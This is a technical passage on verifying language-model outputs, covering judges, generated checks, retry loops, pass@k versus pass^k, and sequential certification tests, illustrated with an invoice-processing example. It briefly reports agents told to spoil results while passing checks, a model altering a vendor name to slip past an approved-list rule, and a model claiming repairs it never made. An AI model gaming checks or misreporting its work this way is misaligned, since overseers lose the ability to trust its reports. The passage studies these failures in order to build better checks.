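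Giving a judge better evidence may help more than buying a better judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on seven benchmarks and found that the evidence a judge saw mattered more than the choice of judge. Answers to questions and instructions got worse when a system revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the relevant material.

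Judges can also miss more errors with incomplete evidence than with none. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if cited documents were still in force. Given a correct record from the publisher, they did almost as well as a direct lookup. When the record omitted some replacements, they caught markedly fewer of the citations to those replaced documents than they had from the texts alone. Labeling the record as incomplete recovered most of the loss for three of the four judges, but it also brought back their false alarms.

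A judge sometimes needs evidence that is in neither the reply nor the document. If it reads only the invoice, for example, it cannot tell whether the company has already paid. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends judges that can reread files and query the system before giving a verdict. For the payment question, a programmer could write the database query directly, without needing a judge.

### Checks that models write

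Programmers can also have a model write the checks. In 2024 Shreya Shankar and colleagues published SPADE, which generates assertions for a pipeline's outputs and selects among them. In EvalGen, from the same year, a person grades sample outputs and the tool picks the candidate checks that agree best with the grades. People who used it revised their criteria as they graded, which suggests that a contract written before anyone has seen real outputs will often state the wrong conditions. PROMPTEVALS, from 2025, collects developers' prompts with conditions that the outputs should meet.

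A check derived from a prompt can cover only what is in the prompt. Such a check can still be useful, because the ledger prompt included a rule against deleting rows, and a generator given that prompt might have produced the missing check.

False alarms are a serious problem with generated checks. In the SWE-bench audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote new tests to close the loopholes, and 61.9% of these tests wrongly rejected the known correct repair. A programmer can find many such faults with little effort by running each new check on outputs already known to be good, but this won't find the bad outputs that the check lets through.

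Models can attack checks to help find the ones that pass bad results. Bhardwaj and colleagues told five agents the purpose of a task and showed them a good result, but not the check. They then asked the agents to spoil the result while keeping to the letter of the requirement. The agents' 38 attempts exposed 16 defects. In one type of attack, the agent kept the heading of a required contract clause but negated the obligation beneath it.

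### Measuring a check on a labelled sample

The company in the running example has a labelled sample, because an accountant compared all 1,000 replies with their invoices. The contract caught 40 of the 50 bad ones, but another 50 might have given a different count. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

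Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| False-rejection rate | 19 of 950 | 2.0% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| Accepted-error rate | 10 of 941 | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.9% |

The catch rate is the least certain figure because only 50 replies were bad. The accountant could save time by labelling all 59 rejected replies but only a random 300 of the 941 that passed. If 3 of those 300 were bad, the company would estimate about 9 accepted errors in total and a catch rate of 81%. But the interval for the error rate among passed replies would run from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the catch rate could be from about 59% to 93%. If the accountant labelled only rejected replies, the company would learn nothing about accepted errors.

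Damaging good replies is a quicker way to get bad cases, but the resulting catch rate applies only to the kinds of damage tried. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks accepted none of 171 results that the team had emptied or overwritten (upper limit of the interval 2.2%). The team then tested the same checks on a new kind of damage, which removed a result's content but kept its structure. The checks accepted 14 of 60 of these results (23.3%, interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

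The labels need checking too. The second test first appeared to show 21 false acceptances, but in seven of them the damaged result still met the requirement. In an earlier test, an agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labeled the change an error. The check correctly passed it, and the team would have altered a correct check if it had trusted the label.

### Accepting, rejecting and asking a person

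If a judge returns a score between 0 and 1, the company can set two thresholds. It accepts replies that score above the upper one, rejects those at or below the lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk. A labelled sample shows what each choice would cost. These counts are invented:

| Judge's score | Good replies | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 5 | 25 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.5 | 15 | 12 |
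| above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 80 | 8 |
| above 0.9 | 850 | 5 |

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the company accepts 855 replies, of which 5 are bad (0.6%), and the clerk reads 115. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.5 leaves the clerk 27 to read but raises the share of accepted replies that are bad to 1.4%.

Fixed thresholds go out of date when the invoices or the model change. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, adjust them continuously. Their method sends uncertain replies to an oracle, a costly source of correct answers, which for the company could be the accountant. It also sends a random share of the accepted and rejected replies, because otherwise it would never discover that it was accepting bad ones. Whenever the oracle finds that a reply is wrong, the method moves the upper threshold $\tau_A$:

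$$\tau_A \leftarrow \tau_A + \eta\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{accepted}] - \alpha}{q}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of wrong replies the company will accept, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $q$ is the probability that the oracle saw this reply. The bracket equals 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, $\eta$ is 0.01, and the accountant checks one in ten accepted replies, so $q$ is 0.1. Each wrong reply found among the accepted ones raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.8/0.1, or 0.08. Each wrong reply in the uncertain range lowers it by 0.002. Dividing by $q$ counts each error found among the accepted replies as ten, since nine others probably went unseen. The adjustments balance when the method accepts one in five of the wrong replies. A similar rule moves the lower threshold to limit false rejections.

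Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, the share of wrong replies their method accepts stays below a target $\alpha$ plus an allowance that shrinks as data accumulate. The result holds even if the inputs change or the judges are poor. In tests on mathematics, logic puzzles and trivia with a target of 20%, the method accepted 13.8% to 19.9% of wrong replies and consulted the oracle on 15% to 25% of all replies. It chose between two small, older Qwen models as judges and combined the judge's score with the number of other answers to the same question that agreed with the reply.

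Versions with a single judge also adjusted their thresholds, but they accepted 26% to 84% of wrong replies. Adjusting thresholds alone was therefore not enough to reach the target within the 1,000 to 3,000 replies tested. GPT-4o was the oracle on two of the four datasets, so the error rates reported there depend on its judgments being right.

The target limits the share of wrong replies that the company accepts, which is one minus the catch rate. The accepted-error rate could still rise if the company switched to a model that makes more mistakes.

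## What passing means after retries

When a contract rejects a reply, most pipelines ask the model again and use the first reply that passes. A catch rate applies to a single reply, so by itself it does not show how many wrong replies get through after retries.

### Retrying a single input

Let $r$ be the probability that an attempt is right and $s$ the catch rate. Let $c$ now be the probability that the contract accepts a reply given that it is right, which is one minus the false-rejection rate. Each attempt ends in an accepted right reply with probability $cr$ and in an accepted wrong reply with probability $(1-s)(1-r)$. With the remaining probability, $\beta$, the contract rejects the reply and the program tries again.

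The program makes attempt $k$ only after $k-1$ rejections, which have probability $\beta^{k-1}$ if the attempts are independent. Within $K$ attempts, it therefore accepts a wrong reply with probability

$$(1-s)(1-r)\,(1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots+\beta^{K-1})$$

and a right one with probability $cr$ times the same sum. The sum cancels when we calculate the share of accepted replies that are wrong:

$$\text{accepted-error rate} = \frac{(1-s)(1-r)}{cr+(1-s)(1-r)}$$

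This is the earlier formula for a single reply in new symbols, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Retrying an input therefore makes the program more likely to get an accepted reply, but doesn't make that reply more likely to be right. In the earlier table of 1,000 invoices, $r$ is 0.95, $c$ is 0.98 and $s$ is 0.8. If these probabilities were the same for every invoice, retrying the 59 rejected invoices once would produce about 56 accepted replies, and the accepted-error rate would stay at 1.06%.

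*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a check that never rejects right answers and shows that the error rate rises as $r$ falls. When $r$ is zero, every accepted reply is wrong. This happens, for example, when the contract requires a due date but the invoice has none.

The same happens if the check always rejects the right reply, so $c$ is zero. If the exact text search described earlier were the only check on the amount, it would always reject the right amount but accept the tax figure of 208.00. Retrying could then turn a false rejection into a wrong payment.

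### Why more attempts still let in more errors

Real inputs differ in difficulty. Suppose a step handles 1,000 inputs, half of them easy ($r=0.8$) and half hard ($r=0.1$), and its contract has $c=0.95$ and $s=0.9$ for both. On the first attempt, the contract accepts 78% of the replies to easy inputs and 18.5% of the replies to hard ones. Hard inputs therefore make up about 79% of the rejected inputs, up from 50% of the original set, and their share keeps rising with each further round of attempts.

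| Attempts allowed | Inputs with an accepted reply | Right | Wrong | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 483 | 428 | 55 | 11.4% |
| 2 | 644 | 550 | 94 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 724 | 600 | 124 | 17.2% |
| 5 | 820 | 651 | 169 | 20.6% |
| no limit | 1,000 | 744 | 256 | 25.6% |

The accepted-error rate is 2.6% for easy inputs and 48.6% for hard ones, however many attempts are allowed. With one attempt, most accepted replies are to easy inputs, but with unlimited attempts half are to hard inputs, so the overall rate rises to 25.6%, the average of the two.

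A team can easily miss this if it measures its check only on first attempts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that with endless resampling, the share of right answers approaches the check's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. This holds for each input separately, but in this example the overall precision on first attempts is 88.6%, while only 74.4% of answers are right after unlimited retries.

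Measured difficulty can be as uneven as in the example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Using each problem's own success rate lowers the estimate to 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching models may not help much either, since the success rates of Llama and Gemma-7B on the same problems had a correlation of 0.80.

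### The resampling experiments

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model can match a strong one by generating answers until one passes a check. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They checked each program with the task's original tests, and used the much larger test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether it was correct. For most models, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

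The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the larger tests. For some models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests like these. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs would not have this problem, so retrying against it would be safe.

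Checks have been found to catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. Iyengar found the same pattern on programming tasks, where a stronger model's wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests. But stronger models also write far fewer wrong programs, so the share of their passing programs that are wrong can still be smaller.

Stroebl and colleagues asked how many attempts would be worth making if computing were free. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a fixed penalty, and finding no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. In the example of easy and hard inputs, a penalty of 4 would make one attempt the best choice, because the second adds 122 correct replies, which gain 122 points,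 and 39 wrong ones, which lose 156.

The models tested are now old, and their best retry limits will not carry over to current ones. Errors accumulated quickly for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The reason errors rise is more general, since it requires only that inputs differ in difficulty and that the check sometimes accepts wrong replies.

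### The price of a stricter check

One way to lower the accepted-error rate is to run the check several times and accept a reply only if it passes every time. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate what this costs. If a reply must pass $t$ checks whose errors are independent, then

$$\text{accepted-error rate} = \frac{(1-r)(1-s)^t}{rc^t+(1-r)(1-s)^t}, \qquad \text{expected attempts} = \frac{1}{rc^t+(1-r)(1-s)^t}.$$

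Extra checks help only if they accept right replies more often than wrong ones. With the invoice figures, a second check would lower the accepted-error rate from 1.06% to 0.22% and raise the average number of attempts from 1.06 to 1.09. The checks cost more than the extra attempts. In one test with GPT-6 Astra, a yes-or-no check cost 0.874 times as much as a call to solve the problem. At that price, an accepted invoice would cost the equivalent of 2.0 model calls with one check and 3.0 with two.

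The improvement shrinks if the two checks make the same mistakes, as judges often do. Zhao and colleagues extend their law to this case. They found that their own judge's errors depended on the reply. The judge treated natural mistakes differently from mistakes they had inserted.

Taking a majority vote of several judge calls can also lower the precision reached after many attempts. Iyengar proves that this happens if voting increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real judges met this condition on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on the GPQA science questions.

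The experiments in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* support the law's predictions about the number of attempts better than its predictions about accepted errors. GPT-6 Astra carried out sequences of arithmetic steps and made a mistake on about 4.9% of them. An error-free program checked the work after every 1, 4 or 16 steps and made the model retry the group if anything was wrong. The law predicted averages of 1.05, 1.22 and 2.23 attempts per group, and the measured averages were 1.05, 1.21 and 2.08. Because the program never accepted a wrong result, this experiment could not test the predictions about accepted errors.

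Another test used a language model to check answers in 70 sequences of 16 linked mathematics problems, and every answer was right. Without the check, 65 sequences had no errors, but in that version the model also received the full history at each step, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

### Sending the error message back

The retries discussed so far repeat the same request, but many pipelines also tell the model what was wrong with its previous output. An early example is DSPy Assertions, which Arnav Singhvi and colleagues published in 2023 for the DSPy framework. When a condition failed, the software added the rejected output and an error message to the prompt and ran the step again. If the condition still failed after the last retry, the program either stopped or continued with a warning, depending on the type of condition.

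*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) says a retry should change the prompt because a model at temperature zero will usually repeat its answer to the same request. It recommends that ordinary code identify the fault. If the model repeats itself, the loop should stop and pass the case to a person or a stronger model. Verma's test program follows part of this pattern. It sends validation errors back for up to three retries, but stops at once if the call to the provider fails, since there is no reply to correct.

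The large gains in *Self-Reflective APIs* suggest that an error message can help the model make a real repair if it contains useful information. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested this with two models playing text adventure games. On some retries the model received the raw error, and on others it received the location of the failure, the expected result and the actual one. In a subset of 15 games, results with raw errors did not improve between four and eight calls, while a Llama model given the fuller messages kept improving up to six calls. Ordinary prose worked nearly as well as named fields, so the information mattered more than the format. The full test covered only 50 games.

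Showing the model its mistake can also make it repeat the mistake. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searched a tree and sometimes requested a node they could not yet reach. Silent retries worked better than error messages, because models that saw the error often kept making the same invalid request. *Failing to Explore* therefore allowed up to 20 silent retries before sending any message. Which method works better probably depends on whether the error message tells the model what to do instead.

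Feedback also changes what a pass means, because the new reply has its own $r$, $c$ and $s$. A real repair raises $r$. But feedback that reveals the rule can help the model produce a wrong reply that passes, which lowers $s$.

Suppose an invoice comes from Harlow Paper, which is not an approved vendor. The model reads the name correctly, and the contract rejects the reply. If the error message includes the approved list, the model may change the name to Harrow Paper, which is on it. The new reply passes, and the company pays the wrong firm. The first reply was accurate and the vendor was not approved, so the program should have sent the invoice to a clerk instead of retrying.

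A loop that checks only form offers even less protection. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a system that checks clinical records for missing fields, wrong types, badly formed diagnosis codes and numbers outside the allowed range. Its repair prompt includes an instruction to preserve clinical accuracy, but the validator does not test for that.

A model can report a repair it didn't make, so the check has to be run again to find out whether the output passes. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that sorts material from documents into themes. When some themes failed the system's test, the model repeatedly returned the same ones. The researchers then required the model to explain its repairs, and it sometimes reported changes but left the failing themes as they were.

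Retries can also damage answers that were right. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test in which a detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right. The system replaced every flagged answer with a retry. This repaired 58 wrong answers but spoiled 50 right ones, for a net gain of 8. If $\pi$ is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, $R$ the share of those that the retry repairs, and $D$ the share of flagged right answers that it spoils, retrying helps only if

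$$\pi R > (1-\pi)D.$$

Here $\pi$ was 88%, so the detector's flags were mostly correct. The gain was small because $R$ was only 12%, while $D$ was 75%. The diagnosis the model received with each flag was right only 59% of the time. False rejections could matter more for the invoice step, because 19 of the 59 rejected replies were good.

### Where to set the limit

Most of the benefit of retrying usually comes early. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter coding model achieved 83% of its 50-attempt improvement within four attempts and 93% within eight. Eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about images levelled off at three retries.

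A long job needs a higher limit on attempts per step, because the job stops if any step runs out. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that a limit growing with the logarithm of the number of steps is enough for reliable completion. For example, if each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, a limit of 12 would stop about 2.4% of jobs with 100 steps. Such a job could use up to 1,200 attempts but would average about 200.

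Giving the hardest inputs the most attempts can waste a budget shared by many inputs. Bae (2026, *Give Up to Get More*) calculates that after $k$ planned attempts, one more adds $r(1-r)^k$ to the chance of success, where $r$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This gain is small for inputs the model almost always or almost never solves. If the program checks the result of each attempt, it should next try the unsolved input that the model is most likely to solve.

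Identifying that input is difficult. On the hardest set of problems, using a related model's past results on the same problems raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. For new inputs, predictions of difficulty that took little compute added at most 1.7 percentage points at 16 attempts per problem. A company processing new invoices would therefore have little reason to give some invoices more attempts than others.

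Bae also found that the gain from past results almost disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers. By the accepted-error formula, if 2% of answers are right ($r$ = 2%) and the check accepts all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones, 71% of the accepted answers are wrong.

### Withholding, yield and accuracy

When the retries run out, the program can withhold the reply or use it anyway. *FoodCHA* (2026), a system that identifies food in pictures, returns the label "unknown" with a code for the failed check. The system in *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* still gives an answer but marks it "FALLBACK". The system ran out of retries on 2.1% of questions in one test set and 4.7% in another.

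Using the last rejected reply can undo most of what the check achieved. In the example of easy and hard inputs, 276 of the 1,000 inputs have no accepted reply after three attempts, and only about 3 of their last replies are right. If the program used all 276, the error rate among the replies it uses would rise from 17% to 40%. A warning label prevents this only if the next step acts on it.

Withholding lowers the *yield*, the share of inputs for which the program gets an accepted reply. A program can look very accurate by withholding everything difficult, so reports have to give both accuracy and yield. In InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a benchmark of six reliability layers, voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. The article recommends improving the initial extraction before adding more checks, and replacing generation with fixed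 lookups where possible.

The invoice step can either retry or send the invoice to a clerk. Suppose again that a wrong payment costs £200 and a clerk's check costs £4. If the clerk makes no mistakes, then even with free model calls, retrying is cheaper only when fewer than 2% of the replies accepted on retry are wrong.

The company cannot assume that its 1.1% accepted-error rate on first attempts also applies to retries. Suppose it sends error messages back for the 59 rejected invoices, and all the new replies pass, but 14 of them are wrong. The yield rises to 100% and the overall accepted-error rate to 2.4%. The 14 mistakes cost £2,800, while a clerk could have checked all 59 invoices for £236. The overall error rate might still seem tolerable, so to notice this loss the company has to record how many attempts each accepted reply took and have the accountant check a separate sample of the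 retried ones.

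## What passing means for a step that varies between runs

A contract checks a reply the model has already written, but before a company puts a step into service, it needs to know about future replies. Because those replies vary, the company can at most establish that the step meets its contract with probability at least $\theta$, a threshold the company chooses, and one passing run is almost no evidence of that.

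### Over runs or over inputs

A step's satisfaction rate can refer to repeated runs on one input or to a whole population of inputs. For a single input $x$, it is

$$\rho(x) = P(\text{the output meets the contract} \mid x)$$

For a distribution of inputs $D$, such as the invoices that arrive in a month, it is the average of these rates:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\rho(x)]$$

A step with an average success rate of 95% might have a 95% chance of reading any given invoice correctly, or it might always read 95% of invoices correctly and always misread the rest. The company could catch most errors of the first kind of step by running it twice and comparing the replies, but the second kind would give the same wrong reply both times.

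In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) measured failure rates on fixed inputs by sending each prompt in a safety set to a model 100 times at each temperature. About 5.5% of replies failed at temperature 0, and about 7.6% failed at temperature 1. These are averages over prompts, so they could reflect a few prompts that nearly always fail or many that fail occasionally. Benchmarks often run each prompt only one to three times. If a prompt fails on 5.5% of runs, three runs will all pass 84% of the time.

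### Once in k runs, or all k

If $k$ runs on one input are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1-(1-\rho)^k, \qquad P(\text{all pass}) = \rho^k$$

A step that passes 90% of the time has a 99.999999% chance of passing at least once in eight runs and a 43% chance of passing all eight. Benchmarks call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, names that are easy to confuse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do.

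Success at least once matters if a person or a reliable check can pick out the good reply. Success every time matters when the same kind of request recurs. If Harrow Paper sends an invoice in the same layout every month and the step reads that layout correctly 90% of the time, the chance of a full year without an error is 28%.

Both probabilities can be estimated from $N$ runs with $C$ successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of the first, which averages over every way of choosing $k$ of the $N$ runs. The same averaging works for the second:

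$$\text{at least one: } 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{all: } \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

With 18 successes in 20 runs and $k=8$, the second estimate is 35%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

The two measures differ widely for current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business workflow tasks.

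| Model | Tasks completed at least once in 20 runs | Estimated chance of completing a task all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

The last column uses the shortcut. GPT-5.2 in fact completed 44 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 runs, 77 on none, and the other 386 on only some. Its average success rate was 46%. If that had been its rate on every task, its chance of completing a given task on all 20 runs would have been about one in five million, so its rates must differ greatly between tasks.

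The models ranked differently depending on the measure. Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks at least once, while Claude Opus 5 had the highest all-20 estimate, 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success (58.3%) but second on the all-20 estimate (46.9%), so most of its successes came from tasks it completed almost every time. A company could find such an agent easier to use than one with a higher average, because the company can learn which tasks not to give it.

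*SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar gap in coding agents with only three runs per task. Scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to complete a task in every run rather than at least once. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends sorting tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently and never, then comparing the number of successes on each task before and after a change. This can reveal that a task improved from one success to two, even if it still fails the all-runs test.

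### A verdict with three values

Suppose the company requires a satisfaction rate of at least 85%, and 45 of 50 test runs pass. The observed rate is 90%, but a step with a true rate of 80% could also do this well by luck. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, therefore bases the verdict on a confidence interval. The step passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and the test needs more runs.

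In Bhardwaj's example, the observed rate stays at 90% while the number of runs grows. The table gives intervals recomputed with the Wilson formula used earlier for catch rates. The published limits differ from these by up to 0.003, but the verdicts are the same.

| Runs | Passed | 95% interval | Verdict for θ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.786 to 0.957 | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 0.826 to 0.945 | inconclusive |
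| 200 | 180 | 0.851 to 0.934 | pass |

The step passes at 200 runs, but one more failure would have made the result inconclusive. Bhardwaj's proof that a step below the threshold rarely passes uses a different interval, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower limit for 180 of 200 is 0.8498, so even 200 runs are inconclusive under the rule the proof covers.

With 200 runs, the Wilson version passes a step with 180 or more successes and fails one with 160 or fewer. A step with a true rate of 90% would reach 180 successes only slightly more than half the time. A company that wants a clear answer therefore needs either a step well above its threshold or many more runs.

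The interval also assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty runs on each of ten invoices give less information than one run on each of 200 invoices, because the step may read some layouts correctly every time and others never. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports an interval of 43.1% to 49.4% for GPT-5.2's average of 46.3%, calculated by resampling whole tasks. Treating the model's 10,140 runs as independent would have given an interval less than a third as wide. To estimate an average over invoices, the company should test as many different invoices as its budget allows. Repeated runs on one invoice are useful for measuring consistency. Bhardwaj adds that a provider may cache its replies, in which case repeated requests return copies instead of new evidence.

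### Stopping a test early

A fixed number of runs wastes money if the answer is clear after twenty. AgentAssay also offers a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two hypotheses, that the rate is at least $\theta$ and that it is at most $\theta-d$, where $d$ is the shortfall the company wants to detect. The test keeps a running score $\Lambda$, which starts at zero:

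$$\text{each pass adds } \ln\frac{\theta-d}{\theta}, \qquad \text{each failure adds } \ln\frac{1-\theta+d}{1-\theta}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable chance of failing a good step and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of passing a bad one. The test passes the step when $\Lambda$ falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$ and fails it when $\Lambda$ rises to $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$.

With $\theta=0.90$, $d=0.10$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.10$, each passing run subtracts 0.118 from the total and each failing run adds 0.693, so one failure cancels about six passes. The step passes if the total reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. It therefore passes if its first twenty runs all pass, and fails if its first five all fail. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, while a fixed test with the same error rates would need about 100. Bhardwaj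 gives averages of 52 and 34 for the sequential test, but these do not follow from the formulas in the paper.

A pass from this test means less than a pass in the three-valued scheme. It is evidence that the rate is above 80%, because a step at 80% would pass at most about 10% of the time. A step at 88% would usually pass, although its rate is below 90%. If the company needs evidence that the rate is above 90%, it has to set $\theta-d$ to 90%.

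Wald's test is designed for checking the results after every run, but the interval method is not. Suppose a team recalculates the Wilson interval after each run and stops as soon as the verdict is a pass. For a step with a true rate just under 85%, checking once after 100 runs would give a false pass about 2.7% of the time. Checking after each of the 100 runs raises this to about 8.8%, because a lucky streak at any point can end the test with a pass. With no limit on the number of runs, a false pass becomes practically certain.

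In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this as a common habit, in which a team watches a dashboard and ships when the number looks good. Their remedy treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the rate is at most $p_0$. The test begins with a wealth of 1. After each run, with $y=1$ for a pass and $y=0$ for a failure, it multiplies the wealth by

$$1+\lambda(y-p_0)$$

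where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore look as often as it likes and certify the step when the wealth reaches 20. With $p_0=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.625$, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it, so 26 passes in a row are enough.

In a simulation of 8,000 series of 500 runs at a true rate of exactly 80%, at most 4.71% of the series wrongly earned a certificate at any of six bet sizes. A badly chosen $\lambda$ makes the test slower but does not invalidate it.

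AgentAssay's own experiments provide less evidence about error rates. They consisted of 7,605 trials with five models on tasks in e-commerce, customer support and code generation, and cost $227. In the main comparison, every model's pass rate stayed at 100%, and the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. This shows how quickly the test finishes when nothing fails, but not how often it detects a decline in the pass rate.

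Bhardwaj reports that pass-or-fail testing had zero power in this comparison, while a method based on "behavioral fingerprints" had 86%. A fingerprint summarises how an agent worked, including its tool use and reasoning depth. The method can detect a change in an agent, but the changed agent may meet its contract as often as before. The full system's 100% saving came from reusing recorded runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that old recordings cannot show whether a new version is worse. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation.

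### Sessions with many turns

The invoice step finishes after one reply. An agent that corresponds with a vendor about a disputed invoice may take twenty turns, so the company needs a rate for whole sessions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines one, called $(p, \delta, k)$-satisfaction, using the hard and soft conditions described earlier. For example, the agent might have a hard condition never to reveal another vendor's bank details and a soft condition to quote the invoice number in every message.

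Let $C_{\text{hard}}(t)$ and $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ be the shares of hard and soft conditions that hold at turn $t$, and let $T$ be the last turn. An agent satisfies the contract if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start,

$$P\big[\,C_{\text{hard}}(t)=1 \text{ for all } t \le T\,\big] \ge p$$

and

$$P\big[\,\text{whenever } C_{\text{soft}}(t)<1-\delta,\ C_{\text{soft}}(t')\ge 1-\delta \text{ for some } t' \text{ from } t \text{ to } \min(t+k,T)\,\big] \ge p$$

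In words, in at least a share $p$ of sessions, the agent never breaks a hard condition. In at least a share $p$ of sessions, it repairs every excessive lapse in the soft conditions within $k$ turns. The number $k$ counts turns, not repeated runs. A session that ends during such a lapse counts as a failure even if fewer than $k$ turns have passed.

The definition sets two separate requirements, and a session that fails one may meet the other. If $p$ is 95%, the definition guarantees only that at least 90% of sessions meet both.

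The length of the session matters a great deal. Bhardwaj considers an agent that complies on 99% of turns, independently, for 100 turns. It gets through only 36.6% of sessions without a violation. To keep a hard condition in 95% of such sessions, it would have to comply on about 99.95% of turns. Soft conditions are more forgiving. If the agent complies on each turn with probability $q$ and repairs a violation in time with probability $r$, then

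$$P(\text{every violation is repaired}) \ge 1-T(1-q)(1-r)$$

With $r=0.95$, this gives a probability of at least 95% for the same 100 turns. The result depends heavily on $r$, and measured values vary. In Bhardwaj's tests with seven models, the frontier models always recovered, but recovery rates across all models went as low as 17%. With $r=0.17$, the guaranteed minimum falls to 17%, and the actual probability under independence is about 43%.

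*AgentAssay* describes the same triple differently, with $k$ as a number of consecutive observations and $\delta$ as a limit on a measure of drift. It uses this version when it claims that a passing test establishes $(p, \delta, k)$-satisfaction, so a passing test does not establish that an agent repairs its soft violations within $k$ turns.

### Calculating the probability from the model

If the company can read the model's token probabilities, it does not have to estimate the rate for an input by sampling. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate limits on it directly. Their program builds a tree of possible replies, in which the probability of each branch is the product of its token probabilities. It repeatedly takes the most probable branch that it has not yet settled. If the branch is unfinished, the program asks the model for the probabilities of the next token.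 If the branch is a complete reply, the program runs the check on it. At any point,

$$\text{lower limit} = \text{total probability of replies that passed}$$

$$\text{upper limit} = 1 - \text{total probability of replies that failed}$$

We return to the sample invoice, with the due date written as far as "2026-". As before, the model gives "12" a probability of 0.50, "02" 0.40, and two malformed continuations a combined 0.10. We assume that it follows "12" with "-02" 96% of the time and "02" with "-12" 95% of the time, and that the reply ends there. The check requires a due date on or after the issue date.

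| Calls to the model | What the program has settled | Limits on the satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, since no reply is complete | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 December passes (0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48) | 0.48 to 1 |
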